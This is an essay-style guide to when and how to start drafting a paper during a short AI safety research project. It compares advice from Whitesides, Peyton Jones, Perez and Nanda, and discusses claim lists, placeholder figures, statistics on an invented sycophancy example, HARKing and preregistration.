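# Drafting the paper early in AI safety research

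## What early drafting is and who recommends it

Early drafting means starting to write a research paper while the research is under way. The author works in the order idea, paper, research, rather than the more common idea, research, paper. Even before there are results, the author can write down what the paper would claim, what evidence each claim would need, and how much of that evidence exists. The gaps become a list of experiments to run, and the author rewrites the text as the results come in.

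Many newcomers to AI safety have to decide when to start writing on a short project with a mentor. MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, gives its fellows 10 to 12 weeks of full-time work under one or more experienced researchers, and its summer 2026 round had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Two of its mentors, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, have published detailed advice on how to do research. Perez leads a team at the AI company Anthropic whose work includes keeping AI systems under control and making them robust to attack. Nanda works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and has mentored about 60 MATS scholars. Both think that researchers discover missing experiments when they write their work up, but neither tells them to begin the paper at the start of the project.

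The stronger advice comes from outside AI safety. Its two best-developed versions are by the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, in *Whitesides' Group* (2004), and the computer scientist Simon Peyton Jones, in his talk *How to write a great research paper*.

A living draft is a version of the eventual paper that the author begins during the research and revises as results arrive. It differs from a research log, which records experiments, results and observations in the order they happened. Many researchers who "write as they go" keep only a log. A log is useful for remembering what happened, but it doesn't reveal missing evidence the way a living draft does, because it lists only what has been run, while a draft also contains claims that obviously lack a figure.

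Turning a log into a draft requires reorganizing it, not just adding to it. Whitesides tells his students to arrange a paper by importance, and calls it completely wrong to recount the experiments in order from the first failures to the final success. Peyton Jones likewise warns authors against retelling how they made their discoveries. These four people disagree largely about when to reorganize the log and decide what the work shows.

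### An outline made of data

Whitesides wrote his advice as a handout for his research group, dated 4 October 1989, and the journal *Advanced Materials* printed it in 2004. He regards a paper as a way to plan ongoing research as well as a record of finished research, so he advises students to write and rewrite the outline throughout the project. Over that time it changes from mostly a plan to mostly an outline of the paper.

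By "outline" Whitesides means an ordered set of data, together with the objectives, hypotheses and conclusions that go with them. It contains section headings, figures with captions, tables in their proper format, equations, the subheadings of the experimental section, and the conclusions as a list of short phrases. It has almost no prose, except that the student writes the first paragraph or two of the introduction in full, since those state the objective and why it matters. The abstract can wait until the paper is complete. He wants informative headings, such as one stating that the rate falls as the solvent becomes more polar, rather than "Measurement of Rates". The data can also contradict an informative heading, which is an advantage Whitesides does not mention.

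The student starts with a blank sheet and writes down every important idea, in any order, prompted by questions: why did I do this work, which hypotheses did I mean to test, which did I actually test, what did I measure? On another sheet, the student sorts these ideas into three groups, for the introduction, the results and discussion, and the conclusions. The student then arranges the data within each group as clearly and compactly as possible, which is the slow part. Whitesides may sketch one figure five to ten times before he is satisfied.

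Some of the data will not exist yet, so the student adds placeholder results to the outline. A placeholder result is an empty figure or table with a note on how the data will probably look and how to interpret them if the hypothesis is correct. For example, a student who has measured a rate in three solvents and plans to try two more would include the five-point graph, with two points missing and a note of where they should fall. The student has then made a prediction, and the supervisor can object to the experiment before anyone works on it for a week.

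The student then gives the outline to Whitesides, who adds his opinions and hands it back. They usually need four or five rounds to agree, often with extra experiments along the way, and by then the figures and tables are close to their final form. The student writes the text only after they agree. Whitesides argues that the text takes up most of the time in writing a paper, while most of the thought goes into organising and analysing the data. Student and supervisor can revise an outline many times with little effort, and any text is useless if they do not agree on the outline.

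He insists that students not wait until the data are "complete", because no project ever is. He wants them to propose a paper and an outline as soon as they can see the project's basic structure, which is early but not necessarily the first day. If the data turn out to test another hypothesis better than the original one, he advises the student to write both down and pick the best combination of hypotheses, objectives and data. This makes the outline easy to revise, but also easy to fit to whatever results turned up.

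### Writing as a way of working out the idea

Peyton Jones recommends starting the paper even earlier. His first suggestion is "Don't wait: write", and he illustrates it with the two orders of work described above, recommending the one in which the paper comes straight after the idea. (The talk has existed in several versions, including one recorded in Cambridge in spring 2013.) He gives three reasons: writing forces the author to be clear and focused, it reveals what the author does not yet understand, and a draft lets other people check the work against reality, criticise it or join in.

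Gabriël Konat's *How to Write a Great Research Paper*, a summary of the spoken talk, adds an explanation that is not in the slides. Researchers who build things for months before writing may find that much of their work doesn't belong in the paper, and that they have neglected a point the paper depends on. Writing early exposes these problems while they are easier to fix. In Konat's account, Peyton Jones even treats writing papers as a primary mechanism for doing research. Jason Eisner's *Write the Paper First* (2010) urges anyone with a conference deadline weeks or months away to spend the next few days just writing, even if the experiments are still unplanned.

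Peyton Jones recommends starting a paper with any idea, however insignificant it seems, because writing the paper is how the author develops it. He says the finished paper should have one clear, sharp idea, but the author may not know exactly what it is at the start.

Peyton Jones advises authors to write the list of contributions first. Each contribution has to be refutable, meaning that a reader could in principle show it to be false. "We study its properties" is too vague to refute. A refutable contribution would be that the authors prove a type system sound (roughly, that programs which pass its checks cannot commit certain kinds of error), with a reference to the section containing the proof. The author then finds the evidence for each item and points to it from the introduction. If the evidence for an item doesn't exist yet, that research still has to be done. The result is close to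 a claim list, which contains the one to three statements that the author will defend in the paper and the evidence each needs, although Peyton Jones does not set a number.

Peyton Jones also wants more readers than Whitesides, who has a single supervisor in mind. He recommends showing the paper to as many friendly readers as possible, both experts and non-experts. Each of them can read it for the first time only once, so he advises using them sparingly and explaining what kind of comment would help. He considers "I got lost here" much more useful than a spelling correction. When the author thinks the paper is done, he recommends sending it to competing researchers and asking them to check that it describes their work fairly.

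All of this is advice from experience, and the slides contain no data on whether people who follow it do better. It also may not fully carry over to AI safety research. Peyton Jones draws his examples from programming languages, and the evidence he has in mind includes theorems and case studies as well as measurements. When the result is a definition or a proof, writing it down precisely is a large part of producing it. In experimental work, writing can help a researcher decide what to measure and what would count as deception, but it can't establish whether a language model will deceive its user. So writing probably clarifies thought in experimental AI research too, but the claim that writing is itself the research transfers less well.

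### When Perez and Nanda start to write

Perez described his approach in a 2024 post of tips for experimental alignment research on language models, which studies how to get them to behave as people intend. He distinguishes three modes of research and expects most projects to involve some of each.

In the exploratory mode, at the beginning of a project, the researcher talks to colleagues about which problems are important and tractable, and prototypes ideas with experiments that take a day or less. Perez asks the researcher to write up these quick experiments and get feedback on whether the idea is worth pursuing. The execution mode takes up the vast majority of the project. Perez tries to have an experiment running nearly all the time. He also tries to keep experiments he repeats often under about 16 hours, so that they can run overnight and he can read the results and set up the next ones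 during the day.

The writing mode covers communication both within the team and with the outside world. For the team, Perez often starts a document while he is running experiments and adds plots, statistics and observations as they come in. He keeps it as a record for himself, uses it in weekly meetings and points other people to it. He calls his own example a research log. For the outside world, he usually writes a paper, which takes two to four weeks or more, with first-time authors at the longer end. Only part of that time goes to writing. Authors who already have their main results find that some experiments are missing when they try to make their point clearly, and then they have to run them.

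Perez does not advise anyone in the post to draft the paper in the first weeks. He does not draw that conclusion from his last observation, though an advocate of the living draft could argue that if writing up reveals missing experiments, an author who wrote sooner would find them sooner. The separate paper-writing tips he requires for any paper he mainly supervises are mostly about style and clarity. His mentoring arrangements also suggest an emphasis on experiments. According to MATS's *Anthropic* page, fellows get about a week to try out projects before they state their preferences, and the mentors look for someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly.

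This may be because Perez has another way to find out early that an idea is wrong, which he cares about a great deal, as Peyton Jones does. In a later post on tools for faster experiments, Hughes and Perez say that Perez spends 75% of his working time in "de-risk mode", running quick, cheap experiments to learn whether an idea deserves a longer project. He tested the idea behind many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that gets past a model's safety training with a long run of examples in the prompt, in a notebook of about 50 lines of code. Drafting first saves less work when a test takes an afternoon, so the case for it is stronger where each experiment is slow or expensive.

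Nanda divides a project more finely, into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, the researcher has no definite hypothesis to test yet and just aims to gain information. In understanding, the researcher looks for evidence for and against specific hypotheses. In distillation, the researcher compresses the findings into a few claims, checks them rigorously enough to satisfy a sceptic, and writes them up.

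One of Nanda's examples shows the difference between the two middle stages. "What changes in a language model during chat fine-tuning?" is a question for exploration. Whether chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the marker that ends the user's turn is a hypothesis, and a researcher can say what evidence would count against it. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should have a hypothesis while they are still exploring. For that stage he recommends a document of highlights, which puts interesting results side by side so that connections are easier to spot. This document is closer to a log than to a draft, and a claim list would be premature because the researcher doesn't have any claims yet.

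Like the others, he says that people often notice holes and missing experiments when they write up their work, and he repeats the common anecdote of researchers who did not really understand their project until then. He considers a first draft a great use of time. But he thinks distillation should begin only once the evidence has fairly convinced the researcher that the hypotheses are true or false. He warns that starting to think about a conference paper much earlier can warp the choice of questions and evidence.

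Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) gives a procedure for judging whether that point has come. The researcher lists what the project has taught them, preferably shows the list to someone else, and asks how comfortable they would be defending each item as backed by meaningful evidence. Then they consider why anyone else would care and which parts of the work were hard. Nanda also advises rechecking the critical experiments before moving into paper-writing, if possible by a different method, and would like researchers to verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least 75% of them.

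Nanda typically recommends switching to distillation a month before a conference deadline. On a twelve-week project ending at that deadline, the write-up would start at about week eight. If writing reveals that the results are messier than they looked, he sends the researcher back to understanding or even to exploration, and considers this normal.

Once writing begins, Nanda's method is similar to Whitesides's. The researcher starts with one to three claims, each with one to three key experiments, and writes bullet-point outlines before any full prose. A mentor comments at every step, because responding to an outline is much faster than responding to eight dense pages. The two methods differ in how much the researcher must know beforehand. Whitesides wants an outline once the structure of the project is visible, with missing data marked as missing, while Nanda wants most of the evidence to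 exist already and uses the write-up to find what remains. This difference may partly come from Nanda's field. In a comment on the post by Hughes and Perez, he observed that interpretability projects often stay in de-risking mode almost throughout, with minutes or even seconds between experiments. The structure of such a project may become visible only near the end.

| | When to start | What to write first | Who reads it |
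|---|---|---|---|
| Whitesides | As soon as the basic structure of the project is visible | An outline of headings, figures and tables, with places marked for missing data | The supervisor, usually over four or five rounds |
| Peyton Jones | Straight after the idea, before the research | A list of refutable contributions | As many willing readers as possible, expert or not; competitors near the end |
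| Perez | Research log: while experiments run. Paper: in a later writing phase of two to four weeks or more | Plots, statistics and observations, in the log | Log: Perez himself, the weekly meeting and colleagues. Paper: outside researchers |
| Nanda | Once fairly convinced of the result, typically a month before a conference deadline | One to three claims with their key experiments, as bullet points | A mentor, or failing that another researcher, at each stage |

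## How to start a draft and keep it current

None of the four advocates gives a week-by-week schedule, but a 12-week project is short enough to need one. The schedule below combines their advice with that of several other researchers. It allows about three weeks for exploration, five for testing a hypothesis while expanding the living draft from a claim list into prose, and four for revision and missing experiments. The weeks are only a guide, so a researcher who has a testable hypothesis in week one should write the claim list that week.

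### Exploration: a log, the best results and one paragraph

During exploration, the researcher keeps a research log, a separate document of the most interesting results, and one paragraph stating a provisional claim. The log covers every experiment, including the dull ones, in enough detail for someone else to interpret it. Perez warns in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* that omitting one or two details about how an experiment ran can make its result impossible for a supervisor to interpret. Nanda recommends keeping the document of interesting results to help spot connections.

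The provisional paragraph is debatable. Nanda, in *How I Think About My Research Process*, is comfortable with researchers having no claim yet. Ting (2023), in *Writing a paper is like writing a proof*, gives nearly the opposite advice, that researchers who don't know what they are trying to do should outline a "fantasy paper", with a title, a rationale and sketched figures, to find out which question they should be answering. A paragraph is a reasonable compromise because it takes ten minutes to write and is easy to delete. It can wait if experiments take minutes, but if each one needs days of training, guessing at the paper first takes little time by comparison.

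In *How to win a best paper award* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, who studies machine learning security, says he often writes his best-case conclusion before doing the research. He assumes that every experiment turns out exactly as he wants and asks what he could then say. If the conclusion would only restate the results, he drops the project.

An idea at this stage should get one page rather than a full paper, because it will probably fail. Perez does 75% of his work in de-risk mode, and the Alignment Science team at Anthropic switches to "extended project mode" only sometimes, for larger, sustained efforts. Carlini starts about five times as many papers as he finishes, so if he drafted each one in full, he would throw away about four out of five drafts. One page is enough for the claim, the quickest test of it, and the result that would end the project. Carlini begins with the sub-problem most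 likely to fail, so the quickest test should usually address that sub-problem.

Eisner would write more, and suggests showing people the first two or three pages before running any experiments, because most readers decide whether they like a paper before they reach the results. Showing people these pages tests whether anyone would care about the result, which a quick experiment can't do. The pages are worth the effort when the researcher expects the idea to work but doubts that it matters. Eisner adds that the write-up of an abandoned idea may be useful a year or two later.

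### The claim list and its empty figures

In a 12-week project, the researcher should have a testable hypothesis by about week four. Wilke (2013), in *When should you stop doing science and start writing a paper?*, recommends starting to write as soon as there is one result. He has seen many graduate students fail to get papers out because they always had another experiment to do and never felt ready.

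The researcher now writes one to three claims and lists the relevant experiments under each. The MIT Communication Lab's *Paper writing checklist* (2022) has authors make two lists, one of the experiments they have run, with the conclusion each supports, and one of the claims they make, with the evidence each needs. Comparing the lists shows which claims still need experiments and which experiments support no claim and can stay in the log.

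Matching claims to evidence takes some suspicion. Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* advises researchers to ask whether the evidence could be true and the claim false, and if so how. He also prefers several different kinds of evidence to many similar experiments, and judges how different experiments are by how well the result of one would predict the result of the next. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, gave his students similar advice in a class in March 2026. He wants an experiments section to test one claim in several ways, because five experiments on unrelated claims are unpersuasive.

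The researcher then adds a placeholder result for every missing experiment. Eisner makes empty tables with row and column headers and empty graphs with labeled axes, captions each one, and writes out the full experimental design around them. It also helps to note, next to the expected result, what the opposite result would mean. If the researcher would draw the same conclusion either way, the experiment isn't worth running.

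Some supervisors ask for slides instead. In *Pre-Paper Talks*, Gleicher has students present the work as if it had already succeeded and note what each part depends on. Slides are quicker to make and easier to discuss in a meeting, but somebody still has to turn them into a paper.

At a weekly meeting, the team can also use the placeholders to decide what to do next. Perez wants people to bring a prioritised list of next steps, because others find it easier to rank a list than to invent one. A sensible list starts with the experiment that could most weaken the main claim.

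Researchers should expect to fill the important placeholders twice. In *Writing a Research Paper With Me*, the computer scientist Jimmy Lin advises planning to run every experiment twice, once to find out which experiments are needed and again for the paper. He argues that nobody knows which factors matter on the first run.

### How the wording of a claim sets the evidence it needs

Nanda sorts claims by how much they assert. The table lists four of his types, with invented examples about a training method meant to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

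| Type of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | "In at least one model, the method lowers sycophancy" | One trustworthy case |
| Systematic | "The method generally lowers sycophancy" | Many models and many kinds of question |
| Hedged | "We find suggestive evidence that the method lowers sycophancy" | A result that favours the claim, with the remaining doubts stated |
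| Narrow | "When a user states a wrong fact, the method lowers sycophancy more than a prompt does" | A strong comparison in that situation, and nothing outside it |

Nanda also lists guarantees, which are claims that something is always true, but says he has never seen a convincing one in deep learning. He thinks stronger claims generally make more interesting papers and need better evidence. When a deadline is close, Lin's *general research tips* recommends strong support for a narrow contribution over unconvincing support for a broad one. That seems right for a 12-week project, where a systematic claim may need more models than there is time to train.

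### An invented example

In a made-up example, a draft in week five contains the sentence "Our training method reduces sycophancy in language models." The original model gave sycophantic answers to 40% of 300 questions, and the trained model did so on 32% of a separate set of 300.

The gap is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of the square root of (0.40 × 0.60 / 300 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 300), or about 3.9 points. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±7.7 points, so the data are compatible with a reduction of 0.3 to 15.7 points. The p-value is about 0.04, which means that if the method did nothing, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 4% of the time.

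Nanda advises against using p < 0.05 as a threshold and is sceptical of any exploratory result with a p-value above 0.001. He cites a study of 103 replication attempts in psychology, in which 74% of findings with p at or below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. Those rates may not carry over to machine learning. But there is less excuse for stopping at p = 0.04 when testing a model, because asking it another thousand questions is much cheaper than recruiting another thousand people.

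The researcher was still right to begin with 300 questions, which were enough to decide whether to continue. Perez suggests cutting test sets to 1,000 or even 300 examples to keep experiments fast, and calls 1,000 "pretty safe" and 300 about the minimum for a clean signal. For the paper, the researcher plans to run 1,000 fresh questions per model. If the rates hold, the interval will shrink to about ±4.2 points and p will fall to about 0.0002. But the rates may not hold, because a result that only just reaches significance often overstates the effect. With rates of 40% and 36%, the interval would include zero even at 1,000 questions per model.

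The word "reduces" implies a comparison, and so far the method has been compared only with the untrained model. Adding more questions won't fix this. In Nanda's terms, that comparison supports the weak claim that the method works at all. A reader deciding whether to use the method will want to know whether it beats a line in the prompt telling the model to disagree with users who are wrong. The researcher should try several such prompts and report the best, because people put more effort into their own method than into the alternatives. For now, the researcher adds an empty row to the results table for that prompt.

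"Language models" is plural, and the researcher has tested one. They can add a placeholder for a second model, preferably from another developer, or drop the plural. If the larger run confirms the rates, the sentence changes like this:

- Before: "Our training method reduces sycophancy in language models."
- After: "In the one model we tested, our training method lowered the rate of sycophantic answers from 40% to 32% (1,000 questions per model; 95% interval for the reduction, 3.8 to 12.2 points). The best prompt we found lowered it to [__]%."

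The new version is uglier but much more useful. If the number that fills the blank is 30%, prompting worked at least as well as training, and the paper needs a different claim. If a second model shows a similar drop, the opening can change to "In both models we tested".

A student in Bau's class proposed opening a draft about sycophancy with the question "Is your LLM lying to you?" Bau liked the directness but thought the question was too broad, because the paper studied only one kind of behaviour. He suggested asking whether models are being deceptive when they act sycophantically or are just getting confused. He told the class that reviewers very often reject papers for claims the work doesn't support.

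### From outline to prose

Between about weeks six and eight, the researcher turns the claim list into an outline and then a rough draft. Nanda calls this compressing and then iteratively expanding. To compress, the researcher explains the project to someone and asks them to repeat it back, or plans a short talk about it. Each attempt shows what is missing, superfluous or misleading. The researcher then corrects the claim list and notes how a reader might misunderstand the claims or believe them too strongly.

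To expand a draft, Nanda first writes a bullet-point outline of the introduction, then one of the whole paper. For every part of the full outline, he asks what would go wrong if he cut it, and he cuts it if he has no good answer. He then adds the main results and first versions of the figures, writes the full prose, and edits it repeatedly. He rereads after every step because a mistake in the outline wastes much more time once it has spread through eight pages.

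Writers disagree about how long to stay with an outline. In *Three-phase Paper Writing*, Ritchie (2017) keeps a skeleton until "feature freeze", when the algorithm or system is final and only experiments and other results remain. Until then he can rearrange the argument with little effort. An experimental safety paper may have no system to freeze. The nearest equivalent is the point where the researcher and mentor agree on the claims and expect the remaining experiments to change the numbers more than the conclusions.

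There is a case for writing some prose sooner. Ting warns against doing analysis and writing in sequence, since each changes the other. Bullet points can also hide gaps in an argument because they don't require sentences connecting one point to the next. A good compromise is to write the introduction and methods first and leave the discussion of results until there are results. Bau's students draft those two sections while their experiments are running, and Bau tells them to check later that the paper answers the question posed in its introduction.

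The mentor should see every version, starting with the claim list. In *Writing a Scientific Paper*, Whitesides (2006) uses an early outline to agree on structure and content, the middle stage to get the science right, and the end to fix the prose and the presentation of data. Telling readers the draft's stage saves them from correcting commas in a paragraph that may be cut.

Someone outside the project should read the introduction, since the mentor already knows what it is supposed to mean. Bau has students bring five printed copies to class and mark where they got confused reading each other's. Nanda suggests swapping drafts with someone else who is writing a paper. It makes sense to save one or two fresh readers for the full draft.

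### How often to update

The log needs an entry on the day of the experiment, while the researcher still remembers the settings. Perez asks junior collaborators to send a message after roughly every full day of work, saying what they did, what they will do next and what is blocking them. Those messages can go straight into the log.

Updating the draft once a week is usually enough. The day before the mentor meeting is a good time, since Perez wants plots and tables on slides at the meeting and the same figures can fill the draft's placeholders. At each update, the researcher goes through the claim list and marks each claim as supported, weakened or untested. A result that overturns a claim should go into the draft right away, because collaborators may be planning experiments around that claim.

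Eisner wants more frequent updates. He puts every new idea into the relevant section at once, if only as a note, and has scripts regenerate the tables and graphs so the document always shows the current results. The scripts also prevent copying errors. They are worth setting up for a figure that will change ten times, but probably not for a notebook that tests an idea in an afternoon. In *Just start writing*, Blekhman also recommends writing up results and their interpretation as they arrive, to catch ideas that don't hold up before spending another six months on them. In a 12-week project, even three weeks spent on such an idea would waste a quarter of the time.

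### The last month

From week nine, the paper takes priority. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Writing a good scientific paper* describes not writing the paper as the most common and worst mistake, which students make because they focus on code and results and ignore the text. Perez estimates that a paper takes two to four weeks or more, which also leaves little spare time.

The start of this month is the time to run the final versions of the key experiments. Nanda notes that researchers by then have a much better idea of which evidence would be convincing, and he suggests going back to run a more decisive experiment if there is time. It helps to set a cut-off, perhaps the end of week ten, after which researchers narrow the claim if an experiment is missing rather than start another run, because a week-long training run that fails in week eleven leaves no time to repeat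 it.

Nanda advises spending about equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else combined. He says he is only half joking, since far more people read the abstract than the methods.

### Signs that a draft is failing

The most tempting mistake is to polish the prose before the results exist, because editing feels like progress. Eisner would rather submit a clear paper with incomplete experiments than a sloppy one with complete experiments, because readers of most papers in his field will reuse the method and care less about the exact results. But he makes an exception for papers whose readers learn something about the world from the experiments, which would include a paper on whether a model flatters its users. A simple rule is to leave a paragraph rough until its figure has data.

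Another bad sign is a claim that no result could refute. No experiment could refute "We shed light on sycophancy", and "may reduce sycophancy in some settings" is almost as hard to refute. The researcher can test a claim by writing down next to it the result that would make them delete it. In the invented example, that could be an interval that still includes zero after 1,000 questions per model. If they can't think of such a result, they should reword the claim before anyone runs another experiment for it.

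A draft has fallen behind the experiments when the abstract still reports 300 questions after the researcher has run the experiment on 1,000, or when a colleague spends an hour criticising a claim that the researcher gave up two weeks ago. Often the draft has become too long to keep up to date. Cutting it back to an outline feels like losing work, but the researcher can revise an outline in the half hour before a meeting.

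## How an early draft can bias the research, and how to prevent it

The main objection to early drafting is that it gives researchers a stake in one result before they have evidence for it. Suppose a researcher writes "our training method reduces sycophancy" in week four, shows it to a mentor and builds an introduction around it. If the claim fails, they have to discard the introduction and explain the failure to their mentor at the next meeting. Wanting to avoid this can distort the research even if the researcher is honest.

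An early draft can affect which experiments researchers run. The draft has empty figures for the experiments that would support the claim, so filling them feels like progress, while an experiment that might point to another explanation has no place in the outline. The draft also affects what researchers notice. They put a result that fits the claim straight into its figure, but look for a bug when a result doesn't fit. They often find one, because research code usually has some. If they check only the unwelcome results, most of the errors they miss will favour the claim.

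Having a stake in the drafted result also affects when researchers stop collecting data, and stopping early is especially tempting when the paper is finished except for one figure. If the method has no effect, a researcher who checks for significance after each of five equal batches of questions, and stops at the first result with p < 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false positive, compared with 5% for a single test.

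Researchers who write the paper at the end also have favourite ideas, so writing late doesn't remove the bias. Drafting early makes a favourite idea harder to give up, but it also puts the idea on paper, where someone can compare it with the results.

### Nanda's two warnings

Nanda's first warning is that planning for a conference paper from the start can lead people to choose questions that look good over questions that matter, and evidence that reviewers will like over evidence that would establish the truth. This danger comes from the audience the researcher has in mind, so a list of claims written for a mentor mostly avoids it, but an eight-page draft in a conference template probably doesn't.

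*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* tells researchers to build a paper around a narrative, but warns that looking for a great narrative tempts them to ignore inconvenient results. Starting the draft late doesn't help much, since by then the researcher is already fairly convinced. The guide recommends assuming that the narrative has a flaw and trying to find it, both during the research and again during the write-up.

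He also advises tracking which results came before the claim and which came after, because a successful prediction is more impressive than an explanation made up afterwards. But predicting first was not enough in one of his own projects, which studied universality in small neural networks, meaning whether different networks learn the same solution to a task. Before his team had its key evidence, he worked out the algorithm he thought a network would follow, using representation theory, a branch of mathematics that describes symmetries with matrices. He felt very confident, but follow-up work found that a different explanation, which also involved representation theory, was correct.

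Making a prediction early can't fix this, because a result supports a claim only if it is more likely under that claim than under its rival. If a result has a 90% chance under the claim and a 10% chance under its rival, seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by nine. If it has a 90% chance under both, the odds don't change, even if the researcher wrote the prediction down a year in advance.

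### HARKing, and how a living draft can hide it

Kerr (1998) coined the term HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", to describe researchers forming a hypothesis from their results and then presenting it in the paper as if they had made it beforehand. Kerr cites survey data suggesting that at least some forms are widespread and that many researchers consider them inappropriate.

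Suppose the sycophancy method does nothing and a researcher tests it on ten separate topics. The chance that at least one topic shows a significant difference at p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If only medicine does, and the paper presents medical questions as the original target, readers will think the chance of a false positive was 5%.

A living draft makes it easy to mistake a revised claim for the original one. For example, a researcher might write on Monday that the method reduces sycophancy, then narrow the claim to medical questions by Friday. A living draft requires such revisions as results arrive, but they overwrite the earlier claim, and by week ten the researcher may sincerely remember medicine as the point of the project.

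Early drafting can make HARKing easier or harder to detect, depending on whether the researcher keeps dated versions of the draft. With those versions, anyone can compare the claim from week four with the results from week five and see whether the claim was changed to fit them. Someone who writes only at the end has no such record, and an ordinary research log may not help either, because it may not include what the researcher expected.

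Revision can also hide failed hypotheses. According to Rubin's *When Does HARKing Hurt?*, leaving out a hypothesis that the results did not support is a form of HARKing. He thinks this is acceptable only if the hypothesis was poorly tested and has no bearing on the paper's conclusions. That standard conflicts with the advice to cut a paper to one to three claims. A short appendix listing the abandoned claims would satisfy both.

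Researchers disagree about how much damage HARKing does. Kerr conceded that it is a complex question whether its costs exceed its benefits, and that the question needs research. In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin reviews twelve costs that Kerr proposed and considers it premature to blame HARKing for low replication rates. He argues, among other things, that critics overlook peer review and the public availability of data and materials. That argument is weaker for a 12-week project whose authors release neither data nor materials.

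### Is Whitesides's advice legitimate?

Whitesides's advice to pick the best combination of hypotheses, objectives and data can seem to encourage HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). He adds that finished papers often have different objectives from the ones that justified starting the work, and that "much of good science is opportunistic and revisionist."

Revising a hypothesis in the draft is not HARKing by Kerr's definition, which requires the author to present the new hypothesis as the original one. Whitesides has the student write down both the original hypothesis and the new one. But he also advises leaving out the history of the project, because readers usually don't care about it. A student who follows both pieces of advice can end up with a paper that implies the new hypothesis was predicted from the start.

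The advice is legitimate for deciding what a paper should be about, but it doesn't justify testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. This matters less in some kinds of chemistry, where a rate measured precisely in five solvents shows the same trend whatever the student first expected. It matters a lot in a noisy evaluation with ten topics to choose from, where the researcher should test the new hypothesis on fresh questions. With a language model, that often takes an afternoon. The paper can still put its most important result first, with one sentence explaining how it was found: "We noticed this pattern in an earlier test and then checked it on 1,000 new questions."

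### Registered reports

A registered report is the formal version of writing before the results are in. As Chambers and Tzavella (2021) describe the format, reviewers assess a study proposal, and the journal accepts it in advance based on its question, theory and methods. The authors then run the study and add the results. Reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan and whether the conclusions follow from the data, but the journal can't reject the paper because the result was negative. In ordinary preregistration, authors file a dated plan, often without any review.

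An early proposal for this format closely resembles a living draft. In a 1975 article in the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, Johnson suggested that experimenters write the manuscript first, leaving out only the data in the tables and the presentation and interpretation of the results. They would start the study only after an editor had promised to publish the paper whatever the outcome.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. They suggest that a plausible reason for the gap is that the registered reports had less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both.

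The gap is very large, but researchers chose their own format, and some may choose a registered report because they doubt the effect. The comparison also can't separate the possible causes: ordinary journals may reject negative results, authors may never submit them, and authors may change the hypothesis or the analysis until they get a positive result. A private draft could reduce only the last of these, since it gives no promise of publication.

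Preregistration without advance acceptance has a weaker record. In psychology, 69% of results were positive in 193 preregistered studies, against 68% in 193 similar studies without preregistration. These figures cover many results per paper, so they aren't comparable with the 96%. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 against 116. Careful researchers may be more likely to preregister, but the pattern suggests that a written plan alone may improve a study's design more than it restrains how researchers interpret the results.

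### Trials in machine learning

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* that machine learning researchers still need preregistration, even though they normally test a model on data they have set aside. A researcher who gets a disappointing test score, adjusts the model and tests it again on the same data will get a score that is too optimistic. They compare this to HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), because people can easily do either by accident.

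The choice of problem can also mislead. One example is predicting how widely a social media post will spread. A model can be almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least ten reposts, mainly because so few posts do. When the task is to predict the number of reposts, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both versions might publish only the first.

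Hofman and colleagues propose registering a study twice, once before training and again before using the test data. In the first registration, the researcher records the question, the outcome to predict, how they will split the data, the measures of success and the methods they will compare against. They may look at the structure of the data beforehand, but not at how the inputs relate to the outcome. Hofman and colleagues interviewed machine learning researchers who tried the registration template on a sample problem, and found that several might have produced biased estimates without it. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it rests on a judgement about what those researchers would otherwise have done.

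*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that researchers state in advance what range of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) they will search. In a language model experiment, they could also state in advance how many prompts they will try for their own method and for the baseline.

Similar proposals for natural language processing began with *Preregistering NLP Research* (Van Miltenburg et al., 2021). *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people use "preregistration" for plans whether or not reviewers have assessed them.

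The "pre-registration" workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tested registered reports. *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) announced a full pilot after a small trial in computer vision in 2019. Authors submitted papers without results, reviewers judged the argument and the experimental design, and the authors ran the experiments after acceptance. The proceedings, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 full papers. One evaluates adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail, which is also a topic in AI safety.

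Albanie, Henriques and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2021, saying in *The pre-registration workshop* that they had received several requests to do so. *Pre-registration in a nutshell* lists ten accepted proposals for that year, but dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* lists only three full papers. The other seven teams may have published elsewhere or missed the deadline, so the drop doesn't show that the format failed. The number of papers also doesn't show whether the format reduced bias. Testing that would require comparing them with similar papers under ordinary review.

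Waiting for a decision on a proposal is a problem for short projects. In 2021, proposals were due on 19 September and decisions came on 22 October, almost five weeks later. That wait would use up about 40% of a 12-week project. A dated plan is more practical. Researchers can file one on the websites OSF or AsPredicted and keep it private until they are ready to share it.

### Safeguards and their costs

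The easiest safeguard is to save a dated copy of the claim list every week, with a line on what changed and why, which takes a couple of minutes. Writing software may save every edit automatically, but people are unlikely to read hundreds of versions, so it helps to name the few that matter. Saved versions don't prevent bias, and they help only if someone compares the first with the last and the paper lists the claims that were added after the results.

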